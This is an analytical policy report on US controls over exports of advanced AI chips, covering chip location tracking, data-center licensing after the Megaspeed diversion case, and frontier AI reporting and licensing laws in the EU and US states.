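Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original version would have required location verification on every covered chip exported more than 180 days after the act became law (congress.wiki). A July 2025 draft extended the 180-day period to one year (House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025).

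A later version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dates from June 2026 and is considerably more flexible. It would require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to China or another destination of concern. The Commerce Department could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
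- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company or another entity that the department considers reliable, if a US company or its subsidiary keeps secure control of the chips;
- timed messages to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- another method that shows with significant confidence that no diversion has occurred.

The act could therefore take effect without any chip reporting its location. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from Microsoft about a data center in Malaysia but require timed messages from a little-known local company. This seems sensible, since auditing every trustworthy owner would take inspectors away from looking for smugglers. But it also makes the act's strength depend heavily on the department.

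The reporting duty has become weaker. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee would have required the department to impose a notification duty on export license holders. Under the June 2026 text, the department "may" require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place or when there is evidence of tampering. Owners would first have reasonable time to investigate or make repairs. If the department chose not to require reports, an exporter that noticed 2,000 chips in Johor were not responding might have no new duty to tell anyone.

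The same text would let the department keep a registry of exported chips, with each covered chip's location and current end user. The department could also demand the information it needs for the registry from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. The registry may be more useful than the mechanisms, because an inspector or a server needs a list of chips to look for.

The deadlines run from the day the act becomes law:

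| Time after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | The Commerce Department reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | It proposes regulations |
| 1 year | It issues the final rule and requires mechanisms on exported chips |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | It assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | It may require the stronger mechanisms |

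Rehman thinks these deadlines are far too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but notes that the department could act sooner. The requirement could also end up weak in other ways. The June text would apply only as far as it is consistent with the department's own recommendations, and only to techniques feasible on the day the act passes. The department, in consultation with other departments, could also waive the requirements if they burdened US competitiveness too much and foreign chips outside the rules had become plentiful enough. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

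Some diversions would fall outside the act. FDD Action reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is under investigation because some of its advanced chips turned up inside a Huawei AI processor. The act's June text exempts companies that manufacture chips but do not design them. A manufacturer that unknowingly made chips for Huawei would therefore not have to track them, and Huawei would be very unlikely to install the tracking itself.

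### From committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that the US needs confidence that exported chips will not end up with the Chinese military. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote, while American Compass, which wants the act to become law, reported a vote of 42 to 0. Committees sometimes take a voice vote and record a formal one later, which might explain the difference.

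Supporters then tried to attach the act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Huizenga offered the June text as an amendment to the House version. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

In July, an article in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the act was due to go into the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes put forward by the senators in charge of the bill being amended. The AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, were due to go into the same package. The article also reported significant opposition to all three acts from the tech industry.

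A Reuters story of November 10, in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), described three chip measures as slated for possible inclusion in the defense bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, opposed adding chip provisions, arguing that they would harm the US chip industry. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act was not yet law at that point, and its supporters were still trying to get it into the final bill.

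### What Nvidia has built

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

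Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. At the time, Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

A year later, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US to use the tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Fleet Intelligence verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The announcement came days before Huang's Senate testimony, so political pressure probably influenced it.

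It is now hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least for cooperative customers. The announcement does not establish how well Fleet Intelligence works against a customer who tries to deceive it. Nvidia also has a commercial reason not to check too closely, because it may have to stop supplying any customer it catches. The government audits are therefore important. The requirement applies to neoclouds, so it does not cover a company that buys chips only for its own use.

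### Security, privacy and foreign sales

Any software that lets a chip answer an outside server gives hackers something new to attack. Foreign buyers may also fear that the US could use the same connection to switch off their chips. Huizenga's text partly addresses these worries. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), physical changes to the hardware or anything that would meaningfully weaken cybersecurity. When the department considers stronger mechanisms, it must examine whether they would slow the chips or create new vulnerabilities.

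These limits make the system safer for honest buyers but less useful against smugglers. A stolen chip keeps working even after the government notices it is missing, because there is no kill switch. The check also depends on software and on whatever protection the chip already has for its key, because the hardware is unchanged. This is probably a reasonable trade for now, since a kill switch in hundreds of thousands of chips would be an attractive target for a hostile government.

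A timed message has a modest effect on privacy. It discloses that a chip exists, roughly where it is and when it is switched on, but not the owner's data or models. Owners may still consider the size and location of a cluster commercial secrets. Some countries also restrict the transfer of data abroad, and the June text directs the department to be flexible where such laws apply.

The dispute over foreign sales is harder to settle. Some industry groups worry that tracking would drive buyers away from US chips. Other companies rejected this in a June 2026 letter supporting the act, and proponents claim that tracking would make it safe to sell sensitive chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Either side could be right, depending on what the government does with the results. Tracking could help exporters if it led to easier licenses, which the department would consider under the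 June text. If the government added tracking without easing the existing restrictions, it would inconvenience buyers without making the chips easier to get.

### Chip tracking compared with cloud checks

If all 10,000 chips in Johor were present and responded promptly, a location check would find nothing wrong, even if their owner were renting every one of them to a developer in China. Scott described this problem at the December hearing, citing reports that Chinese developers were using advanced US chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Customer verification could identify the developer, or at least the company that claimed to be renting the chips.

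If the owner used the chips itself, there would be no customer to verify, but a location check could still confirm that the chips were in Johor. If 2,000 of them disappeared, the missing replies would reveal the loss, which a cloud provider that had secretly sold the chips would not report.

| | Chip tracking | Customer verification at a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Whether a chip is in a permitted place | Who is renting the chip, and for how long |
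| Chips that a company owns and uses itself | Covered if the company cooperates | Missed |
| Remote users | Missed | Identified, unless they use a convincing front |
| Smuggled chips | Missing from their approved site | Missed |
| Chips in the US | Outside the June 2026 text | Covered if a US provider rents them out |
| Response to a violation | Investigate, prosecute or stop future sales | Cut off the customer immediately |

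Cloud checks are much better than chip tracking for finding out who is building large models. A location check cannot show whether the chips in Johor are training a new model or running an old one, and the act would not apply to chips in the US, such as those in OpenAI's Abilene supercomputer. A registry of foreign chips would at least show which owners had enough of them to be worth asking how they use them.

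Denying compute to a particular country requires both chip tracking and cloud checks. A Chinese developer that cannot obtain smuggled chips may rent chips abroad, and blocking rentals gives it more reason to smuggle. Tracking has a practical advantage because a few chip designers can build the mechanism for nearly all exported AI chips, while cloud checks depend on every provider a developer might try.

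In principle, a chip could report more than its location. Huizenga's text would have the Commerce Department study how to detect both illegal access to chips and illegal diversion, but the mandatory mechanism would only have to detect diversion. A mechanism that also identified remote users would make tracking more like a check by a cloud provider. It would also have to collect much more information about the owner's business, which would give foreign buyers a stronger case for refusing it.

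### The chips already installed

The act would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country after the rule takes effect. If Congress passed it in December 2026 and the department used the full year, new exports would need a mechanism from December 2027. The 10,000 chips in Johor would not need one if they had arrived before then and stayed with the same owner.

Coverage grows faster when the stock of chips grows faster. If the computing power of AI chips outside the US doubles every year, all new exports comply and no old chips retire, the new rule would cover half of that computing power by December 2028 and three-quarters by December 2029. With growth of 50% a year, it would cover only 56% by the end of 2029. These figures are optimistic because chips from non-US designers might not comply at all.

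A high percentage of tracked compute can also be misleading, because in this calculation the untracked part shrinks as a share of the total while its computing power stays the same. That is tolerable if the government mainly wants a picture of the market, but less so if it wants to keep compute from a particular developer, which could look for older, untracked chips. If those chips lasted five years, some would remain in use until the end of 2032.

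Software could shorten the wait. Supporters of the act say location checks can run on existing hardware, and a supplier such as Nvidia can make installing them a condition of future sales. Owners who want more chips would then have a good reason to add tracking to the ones they own. But smugglers would not install it, and the chips they have already taken to China would stay untracked until they wore out.

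## Chip licenses that depend on who uses the data center

Even if all 10,000 Nvidia chips in Johor are where they should be, a Chinese developer may be using them over the internet. To address this, the US government made some chip exports depend on who the data center's customers are, starting in November 2026. A data center that wants more chips therefore has to find out who its customers are, and the chip seller has to ask about them. This combines a chip control with a check by the compute provider. The Commerce Department took this indirect route largely because of how it had long interpreted US export law.

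### Why renting a chip was not an export

Export law mostly deals with things that cross a border. If a data center in Singapore rents H100s to a company in Shanghai, the chips stay in Singapore, and only data and results travel. In January 2009 BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said in an advisory opinion that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting a foreigner use a program on a US server was not an export, provided the foreigner could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

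This mattered much more after October 2022, when the US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. The US later extended the restrictions to chips for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary then needed a license to receive H100s, but it could still rent them in another company's data center.

BIS still had power over the chips themselves. US export law continues to apply to a controlled chip after its first sale, and it covers many chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because their production relies on US technology. The law also counts a change in a chip's use or user as a "transfer", even if the chip stays in the same country. BIS could therefore set conditions on the chips in a data center without declaring cloud computing an export.

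### Approving data centers in advance

In October 2024 the department opened its validated end user program to foreign data centers. A validated end user is a buyer the government has approved in advance, so suppliers don't need a license for each shipment. The program had existed since 2007 for other kinds of buyers in China and India.

The operator of a data center outside the arms-embargoed countries could apply to BIS for approval. It had to list its current and potential customers, describe how it protected its buildings and networks, and explain how its staff would comply with export rules. It also had to accept visits by US officials and report on the chips it received. In return, an approved operator could get chips faster than its competitors, an advantage it would lose if BIS withdrew its approval.

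The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, made this program part of a worldwide licensing system. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those who accept security conditions. The framework split the approval in two:

- Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the US or 18 allied countries and territories. A single approval covered their data centers in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the US and those allied places, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. US companies also had to keep at least half in the US.
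- National status was for companies from anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. Each approval covered one country, with a cap that rose over time to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

A US cloud company with universal status that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia and up to 250,000 in all non-allied countries combined. Apart from small orders, companies with neither status would mostly have had to share a quota of about 50,000 H100s per country.

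The geographic limits did not depend on knowing who the customers were. Even if a company had been careless about whom it served in Malaysia, at least 93% of its computing power would have been elsewhere. But the limits also restricted honest companies, and the US would have had to decide how much computing power dozens of friendly countries could have.

Most of the framework's requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allies, announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Until then, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

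The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also used chip licenses to require customer checks inside China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviews applications to export certain chips there, starting in January 2026. One condition is that the recipient use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Another limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount that goes to US customers. The second condition is much easier to check because the exporter has the sales figures, whereas US officials would have trouble inspecting the customer records of a data center in China.

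### Who needs a license under the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and contains two license requirements. One applies to data centers anywhere outside the US that serve certain customers, and the other applies to shipments to five countries.

A US exporter might have an order for 10,000 H100s from a data center in Osaka. Under the requirement about customers, the exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant volume of compute to a company from China or another covered country. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, and officials can infer it if a seller deliberately avoids learning the facts, so not asking is no defense. The exporter and the data center must both perform "robust due diligence"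 on their customers, including checking who owns or controls them.

If the operator in Osaka lied convincingly, the exporter might have no knowledge and so need no license. The operator would still break the rule when it gave the customer access, because it would know the truth.

The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, more than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The company also cannot lawfully rent through a reseller, because the rule applies to indirect access.

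This test differs from the 25% ownership test in the 2024 proposal on customer verification. A Chinese investor with 30% of a Singapore company would count as an owner under that proposal, but would probably not be the company's ultimate parent. A developer that really moved its headquarters out of China might also escape the license requirement, although its Chinese owners should prompt a careful seller to ask more questions.

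BIS decides applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Egan and Heim also wanted small users to keep their access, but they proposed licenses for listed organizations, while the new rule applies to every company from the covered countries.

### What counts as a significant volume

The rule sets the limit at 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's capacity. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

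989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each operation then counts half as much, so the TPP is the same. This avoids the disagreement that could arise between two providers counting a customer's operations in different formats. The threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At 40% utilization, that many chips could perform the following amount of training in 90 days:

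760 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The same chips would need just over a year to reach that threshold, and more than ten years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ in the revoked US order. But they could perform 10²³ operations in under four days, which is more than it took to train the protein model AlphaFold 2. The limit is therefore low enough to affect many customers who are not training frontier models.

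One reason to set the threshold low is that a developer could combine several clusters. Another is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The rule is also meant to limit running advanced models, which can take far fewer chips than training them. Since training and inference both count, the data center does not have to tell them apart.

The TPP limit applies to the computing capacity a customer can use, not the computation it performs over time. The operator therefore only has to count chips, without estimating how heavily they were used. But a customer with 700 H100s would stay under the limit however long it kept them. After five years at 40% utilization, it would have performed about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, over four times the EU threshold. Few developers would wait that long, because better chips and methods would make the project obsolete.

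An operator could also try to split a customer's chips between sites, so the rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centers, which share work and data over a network as a single system. Suppose an operator gave a Chinese company 700 H100s at each of two sites. Neither site would exceed the limit if the two were separate. But if the customer could run a single training job across both, they would probably count as linked, and the total of 1,400 would require a license.

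Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute for covered customers from the rest. The firm also expects the threshold and the method of adding up capacity to be important subjects of public comment. Honest operators need a clear definition of "linked" to know whether they must apply for a license, but dishonest operators could use that definition to decide how to divide their sites.

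### When the customers change

A data center's customers can change many times during the life of a chip. Suppose the operator in Osaka served only Japanese companies when its 10,000 H100s arrived. If it later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, it would need a license then, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. It would still need the license if the chips were in foreign-made servers, because the rule doesn't allow the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of US content.

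This part of the rule most resembles customer verification at a cloud provider. The exporter may know nothing about a rental that begins two years after the sale, so the duty falls on whoever runs the data center. BIS has to enforce that duty against a foreign company, but it can threaten to cut off the company's future chip supply.

Data centers that already served covered customers above the limit were given 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips to stay competitive, but a much weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

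The license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But a retailer such as Alibaba also develops AI models, and the same chips may suit both uses. Someone would still have to check, perhaps from power and network records, that chips rented for recommendations were not being used to train a chatbot.

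### Licenses for five countries

Under the second requirement, advanced chips need a license for shipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of what anyone knows about the customers. These countries are covered because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

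The 10,000 H100s would therefore need a license to go to Johor even if the operator promised to serve only Malaysian customers. BIS could investigate the operator before the chips left, instead of relying on the exporter to notice a problem.

The five-country requirement exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US, which gives them an advantage over local competitors. In return, these companies send BIS monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft, for example, could receive H100s in Malaysia without a license. But the exemption covers only this requirement, so the rule on remote access would still apply if Microsoft wanted to rent 1,000 of those chips to Alibaba.

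BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. This gives governments a reason to supervise data centers on their territory, even if they have no similar rule of their own.

### Megaspeed

The operator of a data center could itself be dishonest. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of helping to divert Nvidia chips, but no court has found that it did. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complied with US export controls.

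Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Nvidia gave Megaspeed a sought-after stamp of approval within four days of its creation, and that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. After four days, the company could have had hardly any track record with customers for Nvidia to examine.

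The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, US agents and Singaporean police also visited Megaspeed and interviewed Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but announced no charges in the statement.

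Reuters later reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion on paper, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The total includes deposits, loans and overlapping entries, so it doesn't measure completed sales. Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, appears frequently in the records as a customer. One entry is a refundable $2.12 billion deposit from Apex for 615 computing systems.

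The table below shows how far the deals in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) would exceed the new limit. The figure for the server order is based on eight chips per server, the usual number. The Apex agreement is for 44,820 petaflops (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second), and its figure is based on the assumption that these are 16-bit operations. With 8-bit operations, its TPP would be half as large.

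| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s | 12 million | 1 |
| 10,000 H100s, as in the Johor example | 158 million | 13 |
| 2,362 H100 servers that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit ordered | 299 million | 25 |
| Additional capacity in one agreement with Apex | 717 million | 60 |

Given these figures, whether Megaspeed would have reported that its customer was an Alibaba subsidiary matters far more than the exact threshold. Megaspeed's own records evidently named Apex, so a regulator who could see them would have had good reason to investigate.

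Some quantities on the buying and selling sides also match. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips, and an agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules. The 44,820 petaflops equal exactly 180 for each of the 249 Blackwell modules that Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025. These matches suggest that Megaspeed bought some of the hardware for Apex, but they do not establish that it arrived. Reuters could not confirm which deals went through or who ended up using the equipment.

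The first of the two allegations in the case is that Megaspeed gave Chinese companies remote access to chips in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Alibaba called the report "groundless" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*). US rules did not fully cover such arrangements before November 2026, so the access was not necessarily illegal even if the report is right. The new rule clearly targets this kind of access.

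The other allegation is that chips went to China. The records Reuters saw do not show this. Bloomberg reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang, but that does not prove that Megaspeed supplied them. If an operator did send chips to China, asking it about its remote customers would be useless, but a location check might reveal that the chips were missing.

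The July 2025 order for Blackwell modules is also worrying because it came a month after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The seller was Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. If the order went through, Megaspeed got Nvidia's newest chips even though Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Nvidia says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

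BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after the visit to Megaspeed. BIS cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, rather than a finding that diversion had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The seven companies now need a license for any item under US export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and denies that it ever diverted chips.

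The listing quickly affected Megaspeed's landlords. Malaysia said it would advise all its data center operators not to host or serve the listed companies. DayOne, which had rented 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix, told lenders it was ending the contracts, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Landlords can therefore help a regulator, but a tenant that has to leave may take its servers with it, and someone then needs to know where they went.

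The owners of a blacklisted company could also start again under another name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to extend Entity List restrictions automatically to certain affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended the rule that November. The suspension now runs through January 10, 2027, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Until then, BIS generally has to list each affiliate by name.

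The five-country requirement protects against this better than exporters' due diligence does. A new company in Singapore would need a license before it received its first advanced chip, however trustworthy it seemed to Nvidia. BIS could ask who owned it and who its customers were. But a company could still present an honest business plan, get its chips and change its customers afterwards. To catch that, BIS would need inspections or records from someone other than the operator.

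### Arguments about the rule

The department's main argument is that its rules should be consistent. A Chinese company already needed a license to receive the chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says that companies should not be able to avoid that restriction by using data centers in third countries. This is persuasive if the restriction is meant to keep China from training advanced models, because a model trained in Johor is as useful to its developer as one trained in Shanghai.

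One criticism concerns how the government made the rule. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told The Next Web that they had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone else. The government also put the rule into force before asking for comments, as the 2018 export-control law allows. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, a month before existing services need their licenses. Neither point makes the policy wrong, but earlier comments from operators might have clarified how to count capacity across linked sites.

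Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier remote access arrangements "contestable". Advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014 supported the providers, so they have a reasonable complaint if BIS now treats those arrangements as violations. The complaint is weaker for a provider that bought chips specifically for a Chinese company, because the 2023 rules were meant to restrict such purchases.

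Egan and Heim warn that a complete ban on cloud access would drive Chinese customers to other suppliers, and this warning partly applies to the license rule. If BIS refused almost all licenses, the rule would work as a ban above 760 H100s. BIS could avoid this by granting some licenses on condition that the operator report the customer's use. The rule's text allows either approach.

The rule's effect also depends on enforcement outside the US. The Megaspeed investigation took years, involved police in another country and concerned an unusually large company. BIS would find it harder to investigate dozens of operators as closely if each served a few Chinese customers slightly above the limit.

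### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 export-control law to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, including access through a cloud service. The House passed a version in September 2024, but it expired at the end of that Congress. The House passed a new version by a wide margin in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law.

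The act would settle the question that the 2009 opinion raised, because the department would no longer have to find an export or transfer of a chip before acting. The act could also close a gap in the November rule. When Nvidia sells chips to a data center in Virginia, they never leave the country, so there is no export to license. The new license requirement does not cover a Chinese company that rents those chips, though the company would need a license to rent the same number in Osaka. The stalled 2024 proposal on customer verification would have identified such a customer.

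Legal authority over remote access would also let the government license the cloud service instead of the chip. That would work well for cloud providers in the US, which the department can supervise directly. For a foreign operator such as Megaspeed, the threat to withhold chips would probably still be the strongest way to enforce the rules.

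## Licensing and reporting duties for AI developers

Customer checks and chip licenses can keep computing power from a developer, but they cannot show whether its model is safe. Governments mostly turn to the developer for that. Under a reporting duty, the developer must tell a regulator or the public about its models and safety measures, but can go ahead without waiting for an answer. A licensing rule requires it to get approval first.

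### From notification to penalty

Suppose the company that rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days used them all to train one model, with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It would first have to notify the European Commission. The EU's AI Act requires developers to do this within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations or learning that they will. (The Act calls developers "providers". This term doesn't refer to cloud providers here.) The company would pass the threshold on day 29, but because it planned the run, it should probably notify the Commission well before then.

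Next, the company tests the model, for example to see whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether users can get around its safeguards. The company then documents the tests, the results and the remaining risks. Some laws leave all this to the developer, while others require an outside evaluator.

In a licensing system, the regulator approves the model, refuses it, or approves it on conditions, such as better protection against theft or an initial release to a few customers. Under a reporting duty, the company files or publishes its documents and decides when to release the model.

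After release, the developer must report serious incidents, and may have to repeat some of the work if it changes the model substantially. If the developer lies or misses a deadline, the regulator can seek a fine. Some regulators can also order a developer to withdraw a model.

### Laws in Europe and the US states

The AI Act does not require a license. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also apply these duties to models below the threshold. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

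California's governor signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

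New York amended its law to resemble California's. The remaining differences include an exemption for university research and a limit to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
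|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Extra duties for large companies | No | Above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
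| Can the regulator withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |

The example company would have duties in the EU if it offered its model there, but none under the two state laws.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have been much stricter than SB 53. It would have required annual outside audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $170 million, so the first fine could have reached $17 million.

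SB 53 makes a company's own promises legally binding, but the state has no systematic way to check whether the company keeps them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

### Which developers have to report

A law can apply to a model because of the compute used to train it, or to a company because of its size or spending. An advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can tell in advance whether they will cross it. But critics of SB 1047 argued that a fixed threshold could end up covering routine models while missing smaller, dangerous ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). LawAI considers compute a good first filter but recommends combining it with other tests, particularly evaluations of what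 a model can do.

The critics were at least partly right, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic would presumably still count as a frontier developer in California because of its larger models, but it would not have to produce a release report for the smaller ones. A duty that applied to the company could cover all its models.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, combines the two approaches. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

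- Any developer that has started training a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.
- A developer that also had revenue above $50 million, and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, would have to register, publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit.
- With revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, it would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed outside evaluator with access to its unredacted records at any time.

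Spending is a reasonable sign of who can build a frontier model, and it appears in a company's accounts. The bill also counts affiliates, so a company could not escape by splitting up. But a well-funded start-up with no product has no revenue, so it would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have left such a start-up out altogether because it applied the $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer.

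The July bill also requires companies to meet both the compute test and the spending test before any duties apply. A developer that met the spending test but used only 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train each model would have no duties under the bill, however capable its models were. The bill would cover that developer if it applied to companies that meet either test.

### The case for licensing and the objections

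*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the best-known case for licensing, predates all of these laws. In it, Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that its abilities tend to spread. If so, punishing a developer after the harm is too late. They suggested that a government could require a license to release a model widely, and might also need to license development because someone could steal or leak a model before its release.

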